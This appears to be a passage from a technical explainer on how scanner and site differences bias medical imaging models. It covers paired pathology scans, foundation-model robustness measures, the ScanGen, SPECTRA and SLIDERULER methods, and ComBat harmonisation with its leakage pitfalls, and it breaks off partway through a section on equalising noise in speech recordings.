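When a model gives different answers for two scanners, the cause may be a difference between the scanners or between the patients. Paired scans are recordings of the same specimen on two or more machines. The patient, tissue and stain stay the same, so any change in the model's output comes from the scanning. The matched photographs from a phone and an older camera, described earlier, used the same principle.

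Digital pathology, which uses scanned images of stained tissue on glass slides, suits this test because the slides last and technicians can rescan them on other machines without involving the patient. Repeating a CT scan, by contrast, would expose the patient to more radiation.

### What unpaired slides show

Early evidence came from scanners that had each recorded different slides. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) trained networks to find dividing cells in breast tumours, using 200 cases and four scanners. The average F1 score was 0.683 when training and test images came from the same scanner, and 0.325 when they came from different ones. Aubreville attributes the drop to the scanner alone, but the tumours differed too and could account for some of it.

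Most newer systems build on pathology foundation models, which are large encoders pretrained on images of tissue. Developers usually leave the encoder unchanged and train a small classifier on its features, so any trace of the hospital in those features can reach every system built on them. To measure such traces, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index. They took 2,000 small image patches of five cancer types from five medical centres, all from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar features, its nearest neighbours, and calculated:

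robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Both counts are totals over all the patches. An index above 1 means patches with similar features share a cancer type more often than they share a centre. Of ten encoders, only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with a score of 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier identified the centre from its features with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

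The index needs to be read alongside accuracy. Two random patches in this dataset have a 21% chance of sharing a cancer type and the same chance of sharing a centre, so an encoder with meaningless features would score about 1, higher than nine of the ten encoders. Neighbours that share both cancer type and centre add to both counts, which also pulls the index towards 1.

PathoROB, a larger benchmark, uses a revised index that ignores such neighbours:

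revised index = A / (A + B)

The revised index is A/(A + B), where A is the number of neighbours with the same class but a different centre, and B is the number with a different class but the same centre. It lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that, of a patch's 50 neighbours, 25 share both class and centre, 5 share only the class, 15 share only the centre and 5 share neither. The original index is (25 + 5)/(25 + 15) = 0.75, while the revised one is 5/(5 + 15) = 0.25, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

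In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) used PathoROB to test 20 encoders on 28 biological classes from 34 centres, and found weaknesses in every encoder. The scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025), and encoders with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). More robust encoders and corrections to the features reduced diagnostic errors but did not eliminate the risk.

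The revised index can depend on only a small part of the data. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that a patch counts only if at least one of its neighbours shares either its class or its centre, but not both. On Camelyon, the lymph-node part of the benchmark, only 10% to 46% of patches qualified, depending on the encoder, so each encoder was scored on different patches. Their alternative gives every patch a margin, which is positive if patches of the same class from other centres are closer than patches of another class from the same centre. The two measures ranked the encoders in nearly the same order (correlation 0.95), but the margins also revealed weaknesses within each encoder. Even for Virchow2, which had the joint highest median margin, 12.9% of patches had a zero or negative margin.

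None of these scores isolates the scanner, because each centre has its own staining procedure as well as its own machine. In Camelyon, however, three of the five Dutch centres used the same scanner model. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, found that Phikon-v2's features put those three centres into one cluster and each of the other two, which had different scanners, into its own. This suggests that the scanner mattered more than the stain, but five centres are too few to be sure.

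### The same slide on five or six scanners

The public dataset SCORPION removes this ambiguity. To build it, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) scanned 48 slides on five scanners, aligned the images and cut ten regions from each slide, giving 480 regions with five versions of each.

When the researchers plotted the colours and features of all 2,400 images without matching up scans of the same region, the scanners overlapped so much that they seemed hardly to differ. They then subtracted each region's values on one scanner from its values on the others, and most of the scanners separated clearly. Subtraction helps because it removes the variation in tissue, which is larger than the variation between scanners. If brightness varied by 20 grey levels between regions and one scanner added 5 to every value, the 5 would be hard to see among unrelated regions but obvious in the difference between two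 scans of one region.

Ryu and colleagues also measured how consistently a network outlined cancer in the five versions. They used the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. The score averaged 84.9% across pairs of scanners, but was only 75.6% for the worst pair. They then trained the network to give the same answer for an image and a copy with altered colours. The best of three ways of altering the colours raised the average to 90.3% and the worst pair's score to 85.4%, and slightly improved accuracy on the original task.

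Giving too much weight to consistency made the network worse at finding cancer. A network that draws the same outline on every image is perfectly consistent but useless, so researchers have to report both consistency and accuracy.

Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, collected a larger set of pairs at Lunit, a South Korean company. They scanned 323 lung-cancer specimens on six scanners, one of which they used at two magnifications, for a total of 2,261 images. The task was to predict whether the tumour had a mutation in EGFR, a gene that some lung-cancer drugs target. They measured disagreement with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the model's logits, which are its predictions before conversion into probabilities:

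CoV = average over specimens of (standard deviation across scanners / |mean across scanners|)

Suppose three scans of one specimen give logits of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. The mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the CoV is 0.17. Dividing by the mean allows comparisons between models whose logits have different scales, since doubling every logit leaves the CoV unchanged.

The CoV becomes unstable when the mean is near zero. If another specimen has logits of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the standard deviation is still 0.2 but the mean is 0.1, so its CoV is 2. The scanners disagree by the same amount on both specimens, yet the one near zero counts 12 times as much. This weighting makes some sense when zero is the cut-off between "mutation" and "no mutation", because disagreement there changes the answer. But a few such specimens can dominate the average. The CoV can also fall without any improvement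 in agreement. For example, adding 2 to each of the first specimen's logits lowers its CoV from 0.17 to 0.06.

Without any correction, the CoV for five encoders ranged from 0.32 to 0.45.

### Stable rankings, shifting probabilities

A model can rank patients equally well on every scanner and still give the same patient different probabilities on different scanners. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues demonstrated this in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), using 384 breast-cancer slides, one per patient, from a Stockholm hospital. They scanned every slide on five machines from three manufacturers, including two units of the same Hamamatsu model. They tested 14 encoders, with classifiers trained on TCGA slides to predict tumour grade and the status of ER, PR and HER2, three markers that guide treatment.

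AUROC was similar across scanners for most encoders and tasks, though it tended to be lower for tumour grade on one scanner with a lower magnification. But the predicted probabilities shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners. AUROC doesn't change with such a shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, adding 0.5 to every patient's log odds preserves the order but raises a probability of 45% to 57%, which crosses a 50% threshold.

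To see how often the final answer changed, the researchers treated the five scanners as five raters and calculated Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when a model gives the same answers on every scanner and about 0 when the answers agree no more than they would by chance. It ranged from about 0.4, for Phikon-v2 on HER2, to 0.85, for CONCHv1.5 on ER. Scanners can still agree on most patients at the lower figure, because only 8.8% of the patients were HER2-positive. If a model gave positive results at that rate on every scanner, a kappa of 0.4 would mean that two scanners agreed for about 90% of patients, but about 55% of the patients with a positive result on one scanner would get a negative result on the other.

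The two Hamamatsu units served as a control. Their images produced nearly identical features and probabilities, so the differences between other scanners were not just random variation between scans. Virchow was a partial exception because its features differed slightly even between these two units.

The study also shows that consistency between scanners can be a misleading measure on its own. A network trained on everyday photographs had the features that changed least between scanners, but only because it gave all the slides similar features. It was poor at matching two scans of the same slide and at predicting the markers. The most consistent pathology encoders, CONCH and CONCHv1.5, were not the most accurate.

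These results show that probabilities differ between scanners, but they don't show which scanner's probabilities are correct. The image patches also did not line up exactly between scans, which may have added some variation. In contrast, *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found encouraging robustness in several encoders, especially when training included a few slides with different staining. As Thiringer and colleagues note, that study mainly measured accuracy, which can stay high while probabilities shift.

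### Training on paired scans

Paired scans can also be used to train a model to ignore the scanner. In an early attempt, *Mind the Gap* (2022) pretrained an encoder to give scans of the same tissue similar features. The features did become more similar, but a network built on the encoder still outlined tumours less well on some scanners than on others. Some of the network's connections carried early features past the layer where the scans had become similar, and may have carried traces of the scanner with them. The worst results came from a scanner that was always in the training data, so unfamiliar images can't fully explain the differences.

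Carloni and colleagues instead left the encoder unchanged and placed a small network, h, between it and the classifier. They trained h with a loss called ScanGen, which training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = (1 − α) × d(same specimen, different scanners)² + α × max(0, r − d(different specimens, same scanner))²

Here, d is the cosine distance between two outputs of h, which is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The first term pulls together the outputs for two scans of the same specimen. The second term pushes apart the outputs for different specimens from the same scanner until their distance reaches r, which the researchers set at about 1. Without the second term, h could reduce the loss to zero by giving every slide the same output. The weight α was between 0.12 and 0.21, so the first term had more weight.

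For example, if two scans of one specimen are 0.4 apart and scans of two specimens from one scanner are 0.3 apart, the features follow the scanner more than the tissue. With α = 0.15 and r = 1, the loss is 0.85 × 0.16 + 0.15 × 0.49 = 0.21. If training changes the distances to 0.1 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.01.

The researchers trained h on 54 of the paired specimens. At the same time, they trained h and the classifier together to predict EGFR mutations in 1,144 public slides. They tested the result on 224 other paired specimens.

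| Encoder | CoV without ScanGen | CoV with ScanGen | Change | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | −69% | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | −53% | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | −34% | 0.821 | 0.835 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | −21% | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | −8% | 0.736 | 0.770 |

The benefit varied greatly between encoders, and GigaPath's predictions became less consistent between magnifications. The AUROC rose in every case, but the gains are small for 224 specimens and the study gives no margins of error. The falls in CoV are harder to interpret, because ScanGen could have moved the average logits away from zero as well as bringing the scans closer together. Reporting the standard deviations would have shown whether the scans came closer together.

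Adding scanners to the training pairs improved results, up to about five scanners. Three were enough to reduce the CoV across all six test scanners by 27%. Variety also mattered, as the combinations that did worst most often included both Leica Aperio models.

### Changing the encoder itself

Developers would have to retrain ScanGen's extra network for each new task. In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues reported a way to retrain the encoders themselves, so that any task can benefit. Across ten encoders, the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Phikon-v2 improved from 0.47 to 0.81, while the original Phikon reached only 0.63. On Camelyon, whose centres were not included in the retraining, Phikon-v2's features clustered by centre before retraining and by whether the tissue contained cancer afterwards.

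Filiot and colleagues saw no overall drop in performance after retraining, although one encoder did slightly worse on a set of image-patch tasks. They released two of the retrained encoders but did not describe the training data or the loss, so other groups can't tell whether the method depends on paired scans.

A fully described method followed in November. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, which trains small add-on modules inside an encoder, amounting to less than 5% of its size. The training images come from PLISM, a public dataset of 46 tissue types that combines 13 staining procedures with seven scanners. For each step, SPECTRA takes 900 tissue locations under two combinations of stain and scanner. The encoder's features must pick out each location's counterpart from the 900 images in the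 other combination. In simplified form, the loss for one location is:

loss = −log(e^(s/τ) / sum of e^(sⱼ/τ) over all 900 candidates)

In this formula, s is the similarity to the correct counterpart, sⱼ is the similarity to candidate j, and τ = 0.07 is a constant that magnifies small differences. All 900 candidates share the same stain and scanner, so features that identify the scanner do not help find the correct counterpart.

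The researchers kept two scanners and three stains out of training, then tested seven encoders on scanner-stain combinations that included at least one of these five. When the two images to be matched differed only in scanner, the share of correct matches among 256 candidates rose from 75–98% to more than 99%. When they differed only in stain, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. Some of these combinations paired a scanner used in training with an unseen stain, or the reverse, so the figures do not measure performance on unseen scanners or unseen stains alone. The test images also showed the same tissue locations as the training images.

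Every encoder's PathoROB index also rose, by 0.05 to 0.37. These gains are somewhat overstated because the researchers used the index to choose which version of each encoder to keep. A fairer test is the average AUROC on 38 slide-classification tasks that were not used for that choice. It improved for every encoder, by 0.009 to 0.038.

SPECTRA also made some results worse. Calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, increased for four of the seven encoders. This measure differs from the shifts between scanners that Thiringer and colleagues found, and neither retraining study tested whether its method reduces those shifts. On one classification task built from TCGA, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five percentage points. The encoders may have lost either a shortcut, since hospital and cancer type are linked in TCGA, or useful biological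 information. The stain pairs came from neighbouring slices of tissue, which do not contain exactly the same cells, so training on them may have taught the encoders to ignore some real biological differences.

### Calibrating from one slide

A hospital with a new scanner may have no paired scans from it. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, proposed in October to estimate the scanner's effect from the slide itself. Their method, SLIDERULER, still needs pairs for training, but only one scan when in use:

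1. Use the training pairs to find the directions in which changing the scanner moves an encoder's features.
2. To correct one region of a new slide, take the slide's other regions (nine in SCORPION) and match each to similar tissue from a reference scanner, ignoring those directions.
3. Measure how far each of the other regions lies from its matches along those directions, and take the median.
4. Convert this median into a predicted shift for the region of interest, using a formula learned from the training pairs, and subtract it.

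The researchers tested the correction with two encoders on SCORPION. When training included every scanner, the correction brought a region's features closer to those from the reference scanner by 38.5% for one encoder and 21.1% for the other. When training excluded the tested scanner, the figures fell to 25.6% and 16.3%.

Only 6.3% to 8.9% of the benefit depended on using regions from the same slide. The rest remained when the researchers replaced the nine regions with regions from a different slide on the same scanner. A simpler correction that ignored the slide's other regions was better on average for one encoder, but on unseen scanners it made the distance noticeably worse in about 20% of comparisons, compared with 3% for SLIDERULER.

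SLIDERULER also moves the features of images from the reference scanner, which need no correction. A more cautious version reduced this movement by 48% to 84% and kept 80% to 93% of the benefit. SCORPION includes no diagnoses, so nobody yet knows whether either version improves diagnosis. A planned test on prostate biopsies did not go ahead because too few patients met its requirements.

### From sensitivity to a shortcut

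If a model's predictions differ between paired scans, the model is sensitive to the scanner, but it has not necessarily learned a link between scanner and diagnosis. The head CT networks trained only on GE scans gave many false positives on Siemens scans, although their training data had no such link. The predictions of the classifiers in the Stockholm study could also have changed because the scanners were unfamiliar, or because hospital and label were linked in their training slides.

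In the invented two-scanner dataset, the best predictor adds 1.10 to the log odds of cancer for the clinic's scanner and subtracts 1.10 for the screening centre's. If both machines scanned the same person, the predicted log odds would differ by 2.20. For someone whose anatomy gave no evidence either way, the predicted probability of cancer would be 75% on the clinic's scanner and 25% on the screening centre's. An unfamiliar scanner could cause an equally large change, so we can't tell the cause from the size of the difference alone.

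Researchers could separate the two causes by training one model on data with the link and another on data from the same scanners with a phi of 0, then testing both on the same pairs. A shortcut should add a shift towards the class that each scanner mostly recorded, and reversing the link in the training data should reverse that shift. Without using pairs, Grisi and colleagues found that classifiers built on encoders with higher median margins tended to lose less accuracy when the training data contained a shortcut. An encoder's sensitivity to the centre therefore seems to indicate how vulnerable it is to shortcuts, but it can't show that a particular model has learned one.

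Rescanning a slide also doesn't reveal differences that arise before the tissue reaches the scanner. Ebbert and Della Corte tested seven encoders on nine prostate slides from one institution and could identify which slide a patch came from with 81% to 90% accuracy, compared with 11% by chance. Some of that accuracy reflects real differences between the patients, but some may come from cutting and staining, which are the same in paired scans.

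### Cost and machines outside the set

Every additional scanner means scanning the whole collection again. The Stockholm study involved 1,920 scans of 384 slides, and its data can't be made public because they contain sensitive patient information. Training may need fewer pairs than testing, since ScanGen used only 54 specimens, but a laboratory still needs access to several machines or has to send its slides to others that have them. For living patients, researchers often have to scan a substitute, such as the paper-and-ink torso that Amirian and colleagues used, which has no disease for a model to detect.

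A set of five or six scanners also can't cover every hospital. Carloni and colleagues note that Leica and Philips lead the market in America while Hamamatsu dominates in Asia, so a machine learning model tested on the wrong scanners could work less well across a whole region. The close match between the two Hamamatsu units suggests that one machine per scanner model may often be enough. But the photoacoustic units differed much more, and a software update can change a scanner's signature after the laboratory records its paired images.

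## Correcting the data, and what correction leaves behind

Developers who find a device signature in their data can try to remove it at several points before they train a model, from calibrating the machine to adjusting a finished table of measurements. Each correction removes only part of the signature, and some also damage the signs of disease or add new traces to the data.

### Calibration, denoising and resampling

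An operator can measure both parts of a camera's fixed pattern, the pixels' offsets and their gain errors. A picture taken with the shutter closed, called a dark frame (D), records the offsets. A picture of an evenly lit surface, called a flat field (F), records the offsets and gains together. The corrected version of a raw picture, R, is:

C = m(R − D) / (F − D)

Multiplying by m, the average of F − D over the whole picture, preserves the overall brightness. Suppose a pixel has an offset of 2 and reads 1% too high. On a surface with a true brightness of 100 it records 103, so F − D is 101. If m is 100 and the true value in a later picture is 50, the pixel records 52.5. Subtracting the offset leaves 50.5, and the correction gives 100 × 50.5/101 = 50. X-ray operators do the same, taking F with the beam on and D with it off, both with nothing in the beam's path.

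This removes the fixed pattern if the sensor and the lighting have not changed since calibration. It does not remove random noise, so a network could still identify the machine by how strong its noise is.

Calibration can even add a pattern, because the reference pictures are noisy too. The camera in the earlier example had a fixed pattern of 0.64 grey levels and random noise of 5. If its operator averaged 16 flat-field pictures, the average would still contain 5/√16 = 1.25 grey levels of noise, and the correction would add that same noise to every later picture of similar brightness. The new pattern would be about twice as strong as the old one. The operator would need more than 60 flat-field pictures to make the new pattern weaker than the original.

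Technicians can measure a medical scanner's errors with a phantom, a test object with known properties, or by scanning the same volunteers at every site. Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Leakage on Data Harmonization in Machine Learning Pipelines*, point out that this lowers the risk that correcting the data will remove real biological differences. A phantom has no disease, so an estimate based on it can't mix the scanner's effects with those of disease. But the extra scans are costly, and technicians have to repeat them as the equipment changes.

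Denoising or shrinking an image suppresses fine grain, which weakens both a sensor's fixed pattern and the texture that a CT kernel leaves. Neither necessarily hides a difference in noise strength. In the earlier example, two scanners' noise differed by 2%. If the noise is independent between pixels, averaging each block of 2 by 2 pixels would halve both noise levels and leave the 2% difference. Each patch would have only a quarter as many pixels, but a cut-off halfway between the two noise levels would still assign about 96% of patches to the right scanner.

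Colour casts and gradual changes in brightness also survive. Even after the more thorough photoacoustic correction, a device probe could still identify the unit from the remaining signature.

### Matching brightness and contrast

MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so developers usually put scans on a common scale before training. The simplest way is to subtract each scan's average brightness and divide by its standard deviation. Histogram matching goes further and changes the grey levels so their distribution resembles a reference scan's. Because it applies the same conversion curve to the whole image, it corrects overall brightness and contrast but not shading that varies with position, distortions of shape or differences in texture.

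Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, tested how much this helps. They used the same brain scans from 41 sites as the Parkinson's study described earlier, and trained networks to identify the site from three versions of each scan:

| Version of the scan | Site identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Aligned to a standard brain, with gradual shading evened out | 85% |
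| The same, after histogram matching | 85% |
| Deformation map | 54% |

A deformation map records how much each part of a brain had to expand or shrink when software warped the scan to fit a standard brain. The map discards the scan's brightness.

The sites differed greatly in size, so chance accuracy is higher than one in 41. As a check, the researchers divided the scans at random into ten artificial sites. The networks then got only about 10% right, as expected by chance, so scans from the real sites must have differed in some way.

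Histogram matching evidently left enough information to identify the site. The 54% accuracy from the deformation maps is harder to interpret because it may reflect differences between the people scanned more than differences between scanners. The network identified the site for 74% of healthy people but only 32% of people with Parkinson's, and it did better on people over 60 than on younger ones. It also focused on brain structures that change with age. Some scanner effects could remain in the maps too, since the warping software may align distorted or blurred scans less accurately. Souza and colleagues did not test whether a disease classifier would use any of this information.

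### How ComBat works

Statistical harmonisation usually adjusts measurements taken from images, such as the thickness of each region of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The most widely used method is ComBat. According to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, Johnson, Li and Rabinovic developed it in 2007 for gene measurements, because existing methods often needed batches of more than 25 samples and most studies had smaller ones. *Harmonization of cortical thickness measurements across scanners and sites* (Fortin, Cullen and colleagues, 2017) applied it to brain scans.

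For one feature measured on one device, the model is:

y = α + βx + γ + δε

The measured value is y, and α is the feature's general level. The term βx is the expected effect of known characteristics, x, such as age and sex. The device adds γ to every measurement and multiplies people's remaining individual variation, ε, by δ. ComBat estimates these quantities and calculates a corrected value:

y* = (y − α − βx − γ)/δ + α + βx

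Suppose the expected thickness for someone of a given age is 2.50 mm, and the scanner adds 0.10 mm and exaggerates individual variation by 20%. The corrected value for a measurement of 2.84 mm is then (2.84 − 2.50 − 0.10)/1.2 + 2.50 = 2.70 mm.

Estimates of γ and δ from a few people are unreliable, so ComBat puts all the features on a common scale and pulls each estimate towards the device's average across features. This is called shrinkage. For the additive effect, the formula is:

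γ* = w × (estimate for this feature) + (1 − w) × (average over features)

w = nτ²/(nτ² + s²)

Here, n is the number of people measured on the device, τ² is how much the device's effect varies between features, and s² is how much people vary. Suppose s² is 1, τ² is 0.04, the estimate for one region is 0.9 and the average over regions is 0.5. With 25 people, w is 0.5 and ComBat uses 0.7 as the region's estimate. With 225 people, w is 0.9 and ComBat uses 0.86. ComBat shrinks the estimates of δ in a similar way.

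ComBat removes differences in each feature's average and spread. It adjusts each feature separately, so it can miss a device's effect on how features vary together. Correcting a table of thickness measurements does not help a network trained on the original images, which still contain the device's whole signature.

### When the device and the disease are linked

Correction becomes much harder when one device recorded most of the patients. Suppose disease raises a measurement by 2 and device A raises it by 3. Device A recorded 90 patients and 10 healthy people, and device B recorded 10 patients and 90 healthy people, so phi is 0.8. If healthy people on device B average 0, the group averages are:

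| | Patients, A | Healthy, A | Patients, B | Healthy, B | Pooled difference, patients − healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4.4 |
| After centring each device | 0.2 | −1.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 | 0.72 |
| With only the device effect removed | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Centring subtracts each device's average, which is 4.8 for A and 0.2 for B. These averages differ by 4.6, more than the device effect of 3, because device A also recorded more patients. The correction therefore removes part of the disease effect along with the device effect. The pooled difference between patients and healthy people shrinks to 0.72, and the device effect reverses, so a patient measured on A now scores 1.6 lower than an identical patient on B.

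When each device contributes the same number of samples and the classes are equal in size, as here, centring multiplies the true effect by 1 − phi². This leaves 94% of the effect at a phi of 0.25, 75% at 0.5, and none at 1.

ComBat has the same problem if x leaves out the diagnosis. Nieto and colleagues demonstrated this by selecting data in which site and outcome were strongly linked. For dementia or mild cognitive impairment, they took 100 patients and 10 healthy people from one site and the reverse from another. They compared uncorrected data, ComBat without the outcome in x, ComBat with the outcome in x to protect it, and their own method, PrettYharmonize. The age row gives the average error in years, so lower is better. The other rows give AUROCs.

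| Prediction | Uncorrected | Outcome ignored | Outcome protected | PrettYharmonize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia or mild impairment | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Survival of sepsis | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Age | 6.2 | 15.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

When ComBat did not account for the outcome, it removed much of the information the models needed. In the age task, each site had contributed a different age range, and the model predicted roughly the average age for everyone.

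The uncorrected scores are a poor benchmark, however, because the test data had the same link between site and outcome as the training data. Correction may have lowered the scores partly by removing this shortcut. When the researchers selected data without the link, the dementia AUROC was 0.71 with or without ComBat.

### Protecting the diagnosis

Including the diagnosis in x lets ComBat estimate the disease effect by comparing patients and healthy people measured on the same device. In the example with devices A and B, this gives the right answer on average, but the comparison depends heavily on the 10 people in the smaller group on each device. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, showed that later analyses then overstate how certain the result is. For a comparison of two groups, they calculate an effective sample size:

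effective size = sum over devices of 1/(1/patients + 1/healthy people)

Each device contributes 1/(1/90 + 1/10) = 9, for a total of 18. An analyst who treats the corrected data as free of device effects would compare 100 patients with 100 healthy people, which gives 1/(1/100 + 1/100) = 50. The calculated standard error would be too small by a factor of √(50/18), or 1.67. If the disease had no effect, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them about 24% of the time. A larger study with the same imbalance would have the same false alarm rate, because the 18 and the 50 would grow in proportion.

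Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a study that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. The laboratory had measured gene activity on 17 chips, several of which held samples treated with only one of the drugs. When the researchers corrected the data with ComBat, set to preserve differences between the treatments, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the drugs. When they left the data uncorrected and accounted for the chip in the statistical test, only 11 did. In a less unbalanced experiment, the numbers were 1,003 and 377. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* calls the second, safer approach a one-step method because a single model handles both the correction and the comparison.

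The same error can make a useless classifier look good. In *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014) divided gene measurements into two groups at random, so there was nothing real to learn, and added an artificial batch effect linked to the groups. They then applied ComBat to the whole training set, with the setting that preserves differences between the groups. In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of a dataset for testing, the classifiers appeared to tell the groups apart, but on separate data they were wrong about half the time.

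When batch and group coincided completely, the researchers could not set ComBat to preserve the differences between the groups, and the classifiers often appeared to do worse than guessing in cross-validation. ComBat had made each gene's average equal in the two groups across the whole dataset. If a gene happened to be higher in one group among the training samples, it had to be lower in that group among the held-back samples, so the classifier learned the reverse of the pattern it was tested on.

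When some genes really differed between the groups and batch was not too strongly linked to group, ComBat reduced errors on separate data, and cross-validation estimated performance accurately.

### Leaking the answers

Protecting the diagnosis also means that a new patient's data can't be corrected until the diagnosis is known, because ComBat uses x to calculate the corrected value. But the diagnosis is what the model is supposed to predict. If δ is 1, the diagnosis cancels out of the formula. If δ is 1.25 and the disease effect is 2, entering "patient" instead of "healthy" raises the corrected value by 2 × (1 − 1/1.25) = 0.4, whatever the scan shows. A model can learn to detect the entered diagnosis from such changes, especially when there are many features. The scores in the "outcome protected" column above have this flaw, because the researchers had to supply the test outcomes.

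PrettYharmonize corrects test scans without using their true diagnoses. It corrects each scan once for every possible diagnosis, makes a prediction from each version, and uses another model to combine the predictions. On simulated data where only the site predicted the label, a perfect correction would reduce balanced accuracy, which counts both classes equally, to 50%. PrettYharmonize reduced it from 75–83% to 52–59%.

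PrettYharmonize's results on real data are less convincing, because the test sets had the same link between site and outcome as the training sets. In the age task, the four sites covered separate age ranges, such as 19 to 26 and 61 to 79. Judging by the spread of ages at each site, guessing the site's average age for everyone there would give an error of about 3.5 years. PrettYharmonize's error was 4.1 years, so the experiment does not show that it predicted age from the brain better than a model using uncorrected data. A test on people whose age was unrelated to their site would settle this.

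Fitting ComBat to all the data before setting aside a test set can leak information even when x contains no diagnosis. Marzi, Giannelli and colleagues (2024), in *Efficacy of MRI data harmonization in the age of machine learning*, measured this effect with scans of 1,740 healthy people from 36 sites. They tried to identify the site from the average thickness of the whole cortex, its halves and its lobes. The table gives balanced accuracy, which counts every site equally.

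| Age group | Sites | Chance | Uncorrected | ComBat fitted to all data | ComBat fitted to training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 11 | 9% | 45% | 9% | 13% |
| Adolescents | 9 | 11% | 45% | 13% | 15% |
| Adults | 12 | 8% | 40% | 9% | 9% |
| All ages | 36 | 3% | 28% | 6% | 7% |

ComBat removed most of the information about the site, but fitting it to all the data made the removal look more complete than it was. This overstatement was larger for a measure of how intricately the cortex folds. Among adolescents, a classifier predicting the site from that measure was 43% accurate before correction, 16% accurate when ComBat had been fitted to all the data, and 22% accurate when it had been fitted to only the training data.

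The researchers tested both measures in all four age groups. With the proper procedure, they could still detect the site in seven of the eight combinations, the exception being adult thickness. Their significance test allowed for differences in age between sites, so age alone is unlikely to explain the remaining site differences. Everyone was healthy, so these results show how ComBat performs when site and disease are not linked.

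In simulations, the leak was worse when each site had fewer people. With 36 sites of 25 people each, fitting ComBat to all the data reduced the accuracy of site prediction to 1.0%, below the 2.8% expected by chance. This is probably the same overcorrection that reversed the classifiers in Soneson and colleagues' experiment.

### Using the layout of the brain

ComBat does not use information about which measurements come from neighbouring parts of the brain, though a scanner is likely to affect neighbouring parts similarly. *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu, April 2026) introduced Tensor-ComBat, which does. Tensor-ComBat describes each scanner's effect as a spatial pattern with far fewer adjustable numbers than points in the image, then corrects the data much as ComBat does.

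The researchers tested it on maps of cortical thickness from 2,108 scans of 818 people, taken at 58 sites with one scanner each. Before correction, average thickness differed significantly between scanners at 92% of the points in the image, after allowing for age, diagnosis and other characteristics. Ordinary ComBat alone reduced this to less than 0.5%, as did the method being tested.

The new method did slightly better on other measures. When the researchers compared the average images from each pair of scanners, the version of Tensor-ComBat that corrects the brain one slice at a time gave a typical difference 7% smaller than ComBat's and a correlation 0.2% higher. The version that corrects the whole brain at once did not significantly improve on ComBat in this comparison, which the researchers attribute to computational limits on how detailed a pattern they could use. The scanners differed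 most around the cerebellum, at the back of the brain.

Models also predicted age and Alzheimer's disease significantly better after Tensor-ComBat than after ComBat. However, the harmonisation used age and diagnosis, and the researchers appear to have corrected all the scans before cross-validation, so information about the test labels may have leaked into the corrected data and may account for some of the gain. Cognitive test scores are a fairer check because the harmonisation did not use them. Tensor-ComBat improved predictions of one score at all three visits and of another at only the first, and made no significant difference to a third. When the researchers repeated the analysis of biological traits with half the sample, only the advantage for age remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

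### Equalising noise in speech

Sometimes it is easier to give both groups the same noise than to remove it. Amiri and Kodrasi, who showed that a network could learn background noise instead of Parkinson's disease, developed such a method. It adds noise from the patients' recordings to the healthy speakers' recordings, and the reverse:

new healthy recording = healthy recording + a × patient's noise

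new patient recording = patient recording + b × healthy speaker's noise

a = √(healthy speech power / patient's speech power), b = 1/a

The scaling makes each noise equally strong relative to the speech in both recordings. Suppose the healthy speaker's voice has a power of 4, the patient's voice has a power of 1, and the noise behind the patient has a power of 0.01. The patient's speech is 100 times as powerful as that noise. Since a is 2, the scaled noise has a power of 0.04 in the healthy recording, where the speech is also 100 times as powerful as the noise.

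In practice, software finds the stretches without speech, joins them and repeats them until they cover the whole recording. The researchers compared this with an ideal version in which they knew the noise exactly. The table gives accuracy when speech was 100 times as powerful as the noise. The "linked" test recordings had the same link between noise and diagnosis as the original training data.

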